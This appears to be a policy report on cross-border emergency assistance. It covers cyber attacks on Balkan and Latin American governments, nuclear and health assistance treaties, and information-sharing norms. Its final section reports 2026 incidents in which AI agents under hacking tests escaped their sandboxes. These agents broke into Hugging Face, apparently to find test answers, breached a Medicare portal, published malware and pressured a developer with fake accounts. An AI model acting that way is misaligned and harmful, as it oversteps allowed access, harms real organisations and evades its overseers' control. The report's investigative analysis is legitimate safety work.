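Experts who investigate how attackers got in often also learn who the attackers were. In Albania, Microsoft's investigators found that the attackers had operated from Iran, used tools linked to earlier Iranian attacks and hit other targets that matched Iran's interests. The investigators had high confidence that Iranian state-sponsored groups had carried out the destructive attack, but only moderate confidence that the groups behind the original break-in were linked to a known group with ties to Iran's intelligence ministry.

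Albania's government called the evidence of Iran's responsibility "indisputable", cut diplomatic relations and gave Iranian embassy staff 24 hours to leave. The United States and Britain also blamed Iran, and NATO condemned the attack, according to The Cipher Brief (2022). A second attack came within days, so it may have been retaliation. The attacks raised the question of whether Albania would invoke Article 5, NATO's mutual defence clause.

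Publicly naming an attacker can help other countries defend themselves and makes sanctions easier to justify, but it can also put pressure on the investigators. The United States had its own long conflict with Iran, and Microsoft was working for the Albanian government. Neither fact makes their attribution to Iran wrong, and Microsoft published much of its evidence. But a government about to expel an embassy would be wise to have the evidence reviewed by experts who had no part in the response.

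Montenegro's officials named a culprit before most of the foreign experts had arrived. The national security agency blamed Russia without providing evidence, according to CBS News' *Montenegro officials point fingers at Russia for massive cyberattack*. The defence minister also blamed Russia, according to *Russia Aims at Montenegro* from the Washington think tank CSIS. Within days of the agency's accusation, other officials blamed the criminal group behind the Cuba ransomware, which had claimed responsibility and probably had Russian-speaking members. Prosecutors had still not identified the attacker in 2024, according to Balkan Insight's *Press Restart Montenegro Launches New Open Data Portal after Cyberattack*.

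A government can close the attackers' way in, rebuild its computers and restore its services before it knows who carried out the attack. Not knowing is mainly a political problem, because voters and allies want an answer.

### The limits of ad hoc help

Ad hoc help can be fast when the countries know each other, because a single government can decide to send a team without waiting for a council of partners. Within about two weeks of the start of the attack on Montenegro, France had promised support and the FBI was on site. Costa Rica already had agreements with Spain and Israel and relationships with Microsoft and Cisco. The Pacific island state of Vanuatu also got quick help from a long-standing partner. Its government network went down on 6 November 2022, and Australia was helping by 14 November. Vanuatu's prime minister said on 30 November that 70% of the servers were working again.

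These cases provide little evidence about how countries without such partners would fare. All four victims had partners they could ask for help, and their emergencies drew enough attention for journalists and researchers to write about them. Because ad hoc help is not guaranteed, a poorer or more isolated government might ask for it and get none, and outsiders might never hear of the request.

Some helpers may act out of self-interest. Paul Rosenzweig, a former US homeland security official, argued in the Associated Press report on Costa Rica that the United States should want to limit how much ransomware criminals can disrupt the global digital economy. That is a good reason to help a country with many trading partners, but a weaker one to help a small country whose problems are unlikely to spread.

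Foreign teams can also interfere with each other's work. The three in Montenegro came from a police agency, a civilian cybersecurity agency and a military force. A minister may want the tax office to reopen, but rebuilding a server can erase evidence that police investigators need. The public accounts don't mention a clash between the teams. Even so, the host needs one office with the authority to decide which machines to copy before anyone repairs them. Costa Rica nominally had such an office, but its second emergency followed a handover in which the response teams lost continuity.

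Foreign experts also leave before all the weaknesses are fixed. In November 2024 Albania's cybersecurity authority inspected the Tirana municipality's systems, found three weak points and sent a warning by email. The authority's director told reporters that the municipality did not act on it. The following June, the group that had claimed the 2022 attack struck the city, according to Politiko. Albania could now find some weaknesses without foreign help, but it still had trouble getting them fixed.

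### US assistance since 2025

The military programmes behind these missions have continued. Cyber Command carried out more than two dozen hunt forward missions in 2025, according to its commander's Senate testimony, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026). It had completed 44 deployments to 22 countries by March 2023 and has since passed 100 deployments and 30 countries.

The National Guard partnerships are also active. Many of the people who went from Maine to Montenegro in 2022 returned in 2025 for a ten-day exercise with more than 120 participants from four countries. The organisers modelled the simulated attacks on the ransomware methods used in 2022. One Montenegrin officer who played the attacker said the defenders' response was chaotic at first but improved every day. In June 2026, Albania, Montenegro and five neighbours trained with their American partners in Croatia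 (DVIDS, *National Guard cyber teams and Adriatic+ partners participate in the largest regional*).

Civilian funding is harder to trace. After the 2022 attacks, the United States planned a $50 million cybersecurity programme for Albania, including $8.4 million for a response centre in Tirana, according to SeeNews' *US-backed cyber attack response centre opens in Albania*. The centre opened, but it is unclear how much of the remaining money Albania received before Washington cut foreign aid in 2025. It is also unclear how much Costa Rica had received by then of the $25 million that the Biden administration announced in March 2023, which still needed approval from Congress at the time. The EU has paid for training and expert advice in Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia, according to *Cybersecurity in Albania in a new era*, from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

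If civilian aid has shrunk while the military missions continue, countries will find it easier to get American help finding intruders than money for repairs. They may also have to compete for that help. Rudd told senators that Cyber Command had reassigned forces to match the administration's national security priorities, and that its current force was too small for the threats it faced.

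## Agreements on consent, secrecy, liability and cost compared

The terms on which Costa Rica, Albania and Montenegro got help in 2022 are mostly not public. Standing arrangements settle more of the terms in advance, and the table compares five such arrangements.

| | GOARN | Emergency medical teams | EU cyber teams (CRRTs) | EU Cybersecurity Reserve | US hunt forward missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
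| Who may ask | Affected government | Affected government | EU members, EU institutions, partner countries | National cyber authorities, CERT-EU, approved non-EU countries | Host government |
| Who approves | WHO screens candidates, host chooses | Host | Council of the 12 members | ENISA for EU requests, Commission for others | US and host governments |
| Staff | Experts lent by institutions | Medical teams, many verified by WHO | Experts lent by governments | Companies under contract | US military specialists |
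| Role | Mostly advisory | Operational | Mostly advisory so far | Operational | Search only; host removes intruders |
| Who directs | Health ministry leads, WHO supervises | Health ministry's coordination cell | One member runs each rotation | Left to the company and the host authority | US commanders, on networks the host chooses |
| Who pays | Employers pay salaries, WHO pays travel | Mostly the senders | Members lend staff; other terms not public | EU budget | United States |
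| Who gets the findings | Health ministry, WHO and partners | Health ministry | Host; other terms not public | Host authority and EU bodies | Host, and the US with permission |

Under all five agreements, expert teams enter only with the host's consent, and the host pays little or nothing for them. The main exception is when a government hires a company directly, as Albania agreed to do after its 2021 data leak. The government then chooses the supplier, pays the bill and needs no other government's approval.

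The health and cyber arrangements differ most in who can refuse a mission. A health ministry can accept a foreign field hospital without any international body voting on it. In the cyber arrangements, a council of governments, an EU body or the US government also has to approve each mission. This is partly because cyber teams reveal their methods to the host and because working in another government's networks is a political choice.

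The chain of command is also clearer in health, where the health ministry leads and can move a medical team to another town. From the public descriptions of cyber missions, it is hard to tell who would prevail if the visitors wanted to shut down a server and the host wanted to keep it running.

The last row of the table covers access to the findings rather than ownership, because the public terms seldom mention ownership. That omission is serious when the findings include weaknesses a government has not fixed.

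### The nuclear assistance convention

Nuclear emergencies have the most complete set of terms. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which also covers other radiation emergencies. A member can ask other members for help, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency. A member can ask even if the accident happened elsewhere, for example if it is downwind of another country's reactor. The members it asks must promptly say whether they can help and on what terms, but they can refuse.

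Several of the main terms apply "unless otherwise agreed", so the two sides start with a working agreement and need to negotiate only the parts they want to change.

Under Article 3, the requesting state directs and coordinates the assistance on its territory. The assisting party, after consulting the requesting state, names a leader who keeps immediate supervision of its team and equipment. For example, the requesting state could decide which village the team surveys first, while the leader decides when team members have absorbed too much radiation to continue.

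Article 4 requires each country to have a point of contact available at all times, with authority to make and receive requests and to accept offers. A duty officer who could only forward requests to a minister would not meet this requirement.

Article 6 requires both sides to protect confidential information and use it only for the agreed assistance. Under this rule, a hunt forward team would need a separate agreement before it could use confidential findings to defend the United States. The assisting party must also make "every effort" to coordinate with the host before telling the public about its help, but the host has no veto.

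Under Article 7, the assisting party may help for free, and in deciding whether to, it must consider where the accident began and the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. Otherwise the host reimburses it promptly after receiving the bill. The assisting party can waive or postpone payment at any time, so a dispute over costs need not delay the team's departure.

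Article 8 gives visiting staff immunity from arrest and lawsuits in the host country over anything they do as part of their duties. It also exempts them from tax on this work and prevents the host from seizing their equipment. The immunity applies only to people whose names the host has received and accepted, and the host does not have to extend it to its own citizens or permanent residents. Visiting staff must still respect local law and stay out of domestic politics.

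Article 10 puts most of the liability on the host. If a foreign technician damages a tank and contaminates a farmer's field, the host cannot sue the technician or the assisting party. If the farmer sues them, the host handles the case and covers the cost. The host also compensates the assisting party if the technician is injured or equipment is lost. Under the standard terms, the host is responsible even for gross negligence, but not for wilful misconduct.

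These terms favour the helpers with good reason, since a government will lend experts faster if it does not have to worry about lawsuits. The drawback is that the host may be poor and may not have caused the accident.

When countries join, they can opt out of the immunities and tax exemptions, the liability rules, or the procedure that sends unresolved disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. For the liability rules, they can also limit this opt-out to cases of gross negligence. China chose that limited opt-out and rejected both forms of dispute settlement. The IAEA published its first list of reservations and declarations in May 1987, within two months of announcing that the convention was in force, according to the index in IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

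An assisting party therefore has to check which terms each host has accepted. Its lawyers can do this years before an accident and prepare a short supplementary agreement to cover any gaps.

The convention would need some changes to work for remote help. Its liability rules cover damage on the host's territory or in areas under its jurisdiction or control. If a cyber agreement copied them, they would apply when a responder abroad deleted the wrong files on a government server in the host country. If the files were in a data centre in a third country, the rules might not apply, and that country's courts would have no duty to recognise the responder's immunity.

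### The IAEA's assistance network

The convention does not supply trained people, so the IAEA's member states decided in 2000 to create a network to put it into practice, according to the IAEA. Countries use this network, now called the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), to register the experts and equipment they are willing to send.

When a country makes an official request, the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre assesses it and gives initial advice. The agency may then send a fact-finding mission, according to IAEA's *International assistance*. This helps because a government in an emergency may not know what to ask for. Potential helpers also draw up assistance plans. In one exercise, 22 countries and three international organisations answered requests and exchanged detailed plans covering radiation surveys, laboratory analysis, helicopters and medical support, according to PreventionWeb.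 Fifteen IAEA staff worked on the exercise over three days and nights.

In 2022 Peru asked for help with a patient who had developed severe skin lesions a few weeks after a radiology procedure. The IAEA coordinated an international mission through RANET, according to its *Annual Report 2022*. The network can therefore help one injured patient as well as a country with a damaged reactor. It can also send equipment without a team, as in the agency's first RANET shipment to Ukraine, which Nuclear Engineering International reported had contributions from Australia and France.

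IAEA's *EPR-RANET 2018* (2018) notes that RANET played no part in the response to the 2011 Fukushima disaster because nobody requested assistance under the convention. Even detailed treaty terms don't help until a government asks for assistance. The agency later used the lessons of Fukushima to improve the network, and in 2013 it added advice and help at the site of a damaged nuclear installation.

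### Early reports to WHO

Governments will report an outbreak sooner if they do not expect the news to close borders the next morning. Article 11 of the International Health Regulations therefore limits what WHO may do with early official reports. WHO can use them to verify and assess the event and to offer help. Unless the reporting country agrees otherwise, WHO may not make them generally available to other governments until one of these exceptions applies:

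- WHO has declared the event an international emergency.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries.
- There is evidence that control measures are unlikely to succeed, or that the country lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- Travel or trade that the disease may affect calls for immediate international measures.

WHO must consult the affected country before sharing the information, but the country has no veto. Once WHO has shared the information with other governments, it may also publish it if news of the event is already public and people need an authoritative account.

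This compromise suits a spreading threat better than a permanent promise of secrecy, but WHO still has to make a difficult judgement about when to share information. Sharing too early may discourage the next government from reporting, while waiting leaves neighbouring countries less time to prepare. In the DRC's 2026 Ebola epidemic, WHO could share information once an international emergency was declared, a day after laboratory confirmation. Before then, it would have needed another exception or the government's agreement.

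Unofficial sources have less protection. When WHO asks a government to verify a report from a local doctor, for example, WHO must share the information with that government and may withhold the doctor's identity only where this is duly justified. A doctor who fears being punished for reporting may want a stronger guarantee.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Cyber responders need to share warnings more selectively, often several times a day. They use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how far recipients may share information. A British government centre for protecting infrastructure created it in 1999. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of these teams, took the lead in standardising it in 2015, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. The current version has been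 authoritative since August 2022 (FIRST, 2022).

In this invented example, a foreign team helps a national CSIRT remove intruders from the networks of a group of hospitals. The team sends one message under each label.

| Label | Message | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | The intruders are using the chief administrator's account. We will lock it at 2 a.m. | Only the individuals who receive the message |
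| AMBER | The intruders connect from these 12 network addresses. | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know |
| GREEN | The intruders entered through the appointment system and then copied staff passwords. | Others in the security community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Install the supplier's latest update before reopening the appointment system. | Anyone |

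A stricter form of AMBER excludes clients. If an official who receives the RED message wants to warn the ambulance service that the administrator's account will stop working, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires the official to get explicit permission from the source first. The source can refuse, or write a less detailed version with a less restrictive label. The source is also responsible for making sure recipients understand the labels, so a helper should do this before sending the first urgent message. In October 2026 FIRST announced a set of use cases with extra guidelines and examples.

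Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels are quick to use, but a label alone is not a contract and cannot override a court order. Some organisations make the labels binding on their members. FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing body, has put them in its operating rules, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations*.

A non-disclosure agreement gives the host a legal claim if the other side leaks, but lawyers may need days to negotiate one. Such agreements are common in incident response, and so is the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it. The *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019) notes that these practices make academic publication harder. They also make it harder for outsiders to learn whether a mission worked. An agreement could reduce this problem by listing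 in advance which dates, costs and totals the parties may publish.

### How responders come to trust each other

Secrecy rules are of limited use if people do not expect each other to follow them. This trust is hard to measure directly, but some of its causes and effects are visible.

*Global Incident Response* (Droz, 2022), a talk by a former chair of FIRST, describes a case from 2011. A Gmail user in Iran posted a question about a strange browser warning. Germany's national response team noticed the post and traced the problem to DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. The German team passed the case to the Dutch government's team. The two teams knew each other but had no formal contract.

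Investigators then found that hackers had broken into DigiNotar, which also supplied certificates to the Dutch government. Browser makers needed to stop trusting the company, but doing so at once would have disrupted Dutch public services. At the government's request, Microsoft announced that it would hold back its update in the Netherlands for a week. In Droz's view, insisting on paperwork would have taken weeks.

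This kind of cooperation usually grows as teams work together repeatedly. Two teams might start by taking down a fake banking page and move on to harder cases once each has seen the other respond. Replies are a useful sign of trust, but silence can have causes other than distrust. African teams told Droz that large Western technology companies never answered them. The companies said the questions made no sense, and Droz found that the two sides were using terms such as "phishing" differently. A network could measure responsiveness by sending each contact a test request and recording how many give a useful answer within a day.

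Joint exercises and meetings in person also help, according to Dominioni and Hinkel. They found that trust suffers when experienced staff leave, because the relationships are often between individuals. A memorandum may therefore be of little use once everyone who negotiated it has left. Trust can also suffer when a national team is too close to the armed forces. Droz criticised Britain for placing its team within an intelligence service that had hacked the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom.

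Members also show trust by vouching for newcomers. A team that wants to join FIRST needs an on-site evaluation, recommendations from two existing members and approval by the board, according to TechPowerUp. The members who recommend a team risk some of their own reputation if it proves careless.

Members also need to know that a leak has consequences. The Egmont Group is a network through which national financial intelligence units share information about suspicious payments. It suspended Nigeria's unit in July 2017 for repeatedly failing to protect such information, according to Comsure's *Egmont Group Suspends Russia Over War in Ukraine*. Nigeria passed a law making the unit independent, and the network readmitted it in 2018. A suspension with clear terms for readmission can give a government a reason to fix the problem.

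Most of this evidence comes from interviews and practitioners' experience. It makes a plausible case that trust speeds up cooperation, but nobody has measured how many hours it saves.

### The 2022 suspensions

Politics can break these ties even when nobody has leaked anything. In March 2022, the month after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members, including the industrial security team of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Kaspersky had announced the team's admission less than 18 months earlier, with a welcome from Droz, then FIRST's chair.

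Other technical organisations took similar steps. CENTR (2022), the association of European domain registries, suspended its Russian member on 1 March. TF-CSIRT's European directory of response teams lists the accreditation of Russia's RU-CERT as suspended, with an entry date of 28 February 2022, but gives no reason.

FIRST had a legal reason for the suspensions, which Droz attributed to sanctions restricting exchanges of technology with Russia. On a literal reading, even a malware sample sent to a colleague for analysis could count as restricted technology. FIRST could not expect its hundreds of members to risk prosecution so that a few Russian teams could stay.

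Keeping Russian teams as full members could also have reduced what everyone else was willing to share. A Ukrainian responder might reasonably refuse to describe a weakness in the power grid to a group that included Russian teams, since the Russian government could press them to hand over the information. CENTR's board condemned the invasion and said it had to safeguard trust within its community, which included Ukraine's registry.

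Droz nevertheless thought the suspensions made no sense, and compared incident responders to medical supplies, which governments generally exempt from sanctions. Russians are also victims of cybercrime, and Russian networks are still connected to everyone else's. If a criminal group is attacking hospitals from a server in Moscow, the quickest way to stop it may be to contact someone there. Lack of contact had already caused problems in the DigiNotar case, where most of the victims seem to have been in Iran but sanctions made it legally risky for most Western teams to talk to Iranians.

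Droz also argued that Kaspersky was the only serious antivirus company that investigated American state hacking. Excluding it could leave other countries with less evidence about one of the most capable attackers. *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) said the decision called the principle of trust among experts into question. Kaspersky had an interest in saying so, but FIRST had held a similar view. According to FIRST's *Press Releases*, it called in 2019 for limits on the impact of sanctions on responders, and its board said on 25 March 2022 that it believed in broad global participation.

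The case for suspension is stronger for confidential discussions than for basic warnings. FIRST could hardly ignore the law, and Ukrainian members had good reason not to share sensitive details with Russian teams. But a team can report a hijacked server without revealing anything about its own defences. Governments could protect defensive warnings by writing a narrow exemption into their sanctions. Some contact has survived in other settings, as when the Russian national team took part in Dominioni and Hinkel's research in 2025.

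### What to settle before a crisis

Governments should settle a term in advance if a team cannot safely start work without it, or if one side could use the emergency to force a better deal. A minister whose hospitals are offline might concede too much, and the assisting party's lawyers might refuse to sign anything. In a hypothetical outbreak where cases double every five days, cases would rise from 160 to 320 during five extra days of negotiation.

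An agreement first needs to settle who may request and accept help at any hour, and then who gives the orders, including who can stop an action that might harm a patient or damage a network or evidence. A team in an operational role also needs legal permission to act, and both sides need to know who pays if it makes a mistake. The nuclear convention has usable rules for most of this, but a cyber agreement would have to add rules on damage in third countries.

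The parties also have to agree on secrecy before they share information, because a host cannot take back a password or a patient list. The agreement should cover who may see the information, whether the assisting party may use it for anything else, and when each side must delete its copies. The parties should also check in advance whether sanctions or export rules would block the people and tools they expect to need.

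Cost terms are more flexible. Someone must be able to pay for flights and staff on the first day, but the parties can divide the final bill later, as the nuclear convention allows. They cannot usefully fix the number of experts, the exact skills or the list of affected systems until they know what has happened, and they can usually wait to name an attacker.

Publication of the results can wait until the outbreak is over or the intruders are gone. But the agreement should set a deadline for publication, because both governments may later prefer to publish nothing.

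## Who responded to the cross-border AI incidents of 2026

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) entered computer systems without permission. No foreign government is known to have sent experts to help with any of them. The victims repaired their own systems, the developers worked out what their models had done, and governments mostly found out later.

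Many of the agents were taking tests of their hacking ability at the time. In such a test, a developer switches off the safeguards used in its public products and gives the model a practice target in a closed environment. The test is safe only if the model cannot reach systems outside that environment.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the platform, apparently to look for the answers to their test. Dubach summarises Hugging Face's timeline in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The first recovered action took place on 9 July, the models entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July, and the company cut them off on 13 July.

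Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI monitoring. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026), it knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it but did not know whose system it was.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to suspicious activity in their network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July, and until then the two companies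 had been investigating different parts of the same incident.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop it. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June staff traced an alert to the same kind of hacking test, but decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software server. They took the server offline and added protections, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. An international team could not have acted on these signals, because nobody outside the company knew about them.

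Hugging Face removed the agents about two and a half days after they got in, and a team flying in from abroad would have struggled to do it faster. But such a team could prepare for a problem the company had when it tried to analyse the attack records with AI. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access to its models.

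Public bodies mostly gave advice or looked into liability. Australia's signals intelligence agency urged organisations to be careful with AI agents, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). In the United States, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records, and Alabama and California later issued subpoenas, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. The outcome of the complaint to law enforcement was unclear, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent.

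### The Australian Medicare portal

The clearest example of late notification comes from Australia. In November its government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from them.

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs.

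OpenAI took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message the next afternoon, a Friday, during a daily check of the inbox. They began testing the reported weakness on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the national cyber officials and Australia's own AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

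Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September. Richard Marles, who was standing in for him, called the impact "relatively minor" because the files held only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been affected. A government taskforce is examining whether the breach was illegal. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force of its own, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

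Services Australia had the staff to deal with the problem once it knew. The delay was still dangerous because the weakness remained in the portal for almost three months after the agent used it, and a criminal could have found it too. A message to an official point of contact who answers at any hour would have saved days in September, but it would not have prevented the months of delay before that.

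### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

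In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 copied login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen real systems installed it before the library's automatic security checks removed it about an hour later.

Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July. Its first search had missed an incident from January, which staff found in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic disclosed that incident on 9 September, after it had notified everyone affected. By then it had also completed a wider search of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious.

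Every arrangement for sending experts abroad depends on the victim knowing there is a problem. Here the victims had no reason to ask for help, and the evidence was in the developer's files. Anthropic's July account also omitted the organisations' countries, so outsiders cannot tell whether any government should have expected to be contacted.

### A government tester's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. It had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did in hacking tests at the time. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 cases of unsanctioned action across 122 test runs. The cases came from ten of the runs and involved Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.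 Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the cases, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer who maintained it, according to AISI (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer rejected the code. The attempt failed because one developer was careful, which can't be relied on as a safeguard. AISI knows of no real harm. It published a report on 4 August, then scanned about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour.

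### Where the time went

No visiting team took part in these responses, so the response-time sum in the table is adapted to count the time until someone able to contain the damage began useful work, even if that person worked for the victim.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's April incidents | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 July | 19 June | April, day unknown | 25 July |
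| Detection | Unknown | At most 54 days | 85–114 days | At most 6 days |
| Notification | Not needed | At least 30 days | At least 3 days | Not needed |
| Consent | Not needed | Not needed | Unknown | Not needed |
| Mobilisation | Unknown | 3 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| Access | Not needed | Not needed | Unknown | Not needed |
| Total | At most 2.5 days | 87 days | At least 88 days | Unknown |

The Medicare case has the most complete figures. If Services Australia had started work as soon as it read the email, the total would have fallen from 87 days to 84. If it had learned of the breach within a day of OpenAI recording it, the total would have been about 58. Late notification therefore added about ten times as much delay as slow mobilisation. Late detection added more than both together, and a rule on how quickly developers must report incidents would not have shortened that delay.

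The table leaves out another delay in the Hugging Face case, as OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had expelled the intruders, agents in OpenAI's tests were still taking control of more of OpenAI's own systems. An earlier call between the right people at the two companies could have ended the tests sooner.

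These incidents show no sign of a shortage of responders, but they are weak evidence against one. Each had only a few known victims, and nobody had to choose between several governments asking for help at once. They are also only the incidents that somebody noticed and made public. Dempsey cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents across the leading developers. Most may be trivial, but even a small share of serious ones would require many investigators.

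The first shortage might be of independent people who know how to investigate a model. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to review its models' behaviour, and Anthropic signed an agreement with METR within weeks. After a third large incident that summer, the company involved would probably have had to ask METR again or find someone with less experience.

### The evidence an AI incident leaves

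Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Ordinary cyber responders work with records of this kind, which can show what an intruder touched and which passwords to replace. They did not tell Hugging Face which model it was dealing with. To find out why an agent attacked and whether it would do so again, investigators need evidence from the other end:

- the transcript, which contains the agent's instructions, its written reasoning, and each action with its result
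- the exact version of the model and the safeguards in force at the time
- the environment it worked in, including its network connections and any other agents it could communicate with

The developer or tester usually holds all of this. A foreign team sent to Services Australia would have found traces of a break-in, but not the instruction to research medical spending.

The exact version of a model matters to investigators because developers keep many variants, and testing the public one could give the wrong answer. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A differently trained model from the same family as OpenAI's next release later used material the earlier agents had left behind. Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI stopped using the prototype on 25 July and moved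 its copies into restricted storage. This removed the danger and preserved the evidence, whereas deleting the model would have made the investigation much harder.

METR's agreement with Anthropic shows the terms outsiders might ask for. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, about twice as long as a typical GOARN mission, and both sides can agree to extend it.

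### Replaying an episode

Investigators can roughly rerun an incident involving an AI model, which they can't do with a human intruder, if they have the right version of the model and the transcript. They can then change a detail, such as adding a warning, to see what the model would have done.

Investigators cut off the transcript at a chosen point and let the model continue from there many times. They can add a question, such as whether the target is real, or change one piece of evidence and compare what the model does. They can also copy the whole environment and run the model from the beginning. Anthropic used all of these methods on its incidents. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI examined its own incident in simulated copies of the original test.

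Later tests changed Anthropic's account of what had gone wrong. In July it had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It then showed the result of each action separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. The original run had clearly done so for about 1%. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit the possibility, but no less likely to continue. By September Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing its task, and that the company had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

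The replays also showed that a reminder of which systems were off limits might have stopped the attack. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder came just before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. This suggests that a rule stated once at the start of a long task may be weak protection.

A single episode can also make a model look safer than it is. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When investigators replayed the transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

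AISI's findings were similar. In its simulated copies, Mythos 5 often dismissed the people it was targeting as part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in models from other developers, which a company studying only its own models could have missed.

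A replay is a simulation, so a model that says so is right, and its behaviour may not carry over to the real world. This weakness is hard to remove. Anthropic also found that the model's answers changed with the wording of the question, and it relied on other AI models to sort most of the results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That is sensible, because Mythos 5 often said the real internet was a simulation.

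AISI could do this work because it had run the original test and could still use the model. It published the results almost three months after the incident. A rapid-response team would have to contain the damage long before it had such answers, but in the first few hours it could make sure someone saved the transcript and the model.

### The Grok images

In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children, without their consent. Users could upload a photograph of someone and tell Grok to undress them. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* lists the responses. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of Musk's social network X, and Brazil's chief prosecutor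 threatened legal action if the images did not stop within five days. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents.

xAI blocked the images only in places where they were illegal. Just Security blames the lack of international coordination and proposes a rapid-response network of national AI safety institutes that would exchange information on cross-border harms within 24 to 48 hours.

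Faster information would have helped little in this case, because the images were public and major governments reacted within days. Technical skill wasn't lacking either, since xAI's own engineers could change the product. Governments needed a way to make the company act everywhere. The response-time sum omits this because it is based on the assumption that whoever controls the system wants the problem fixed.

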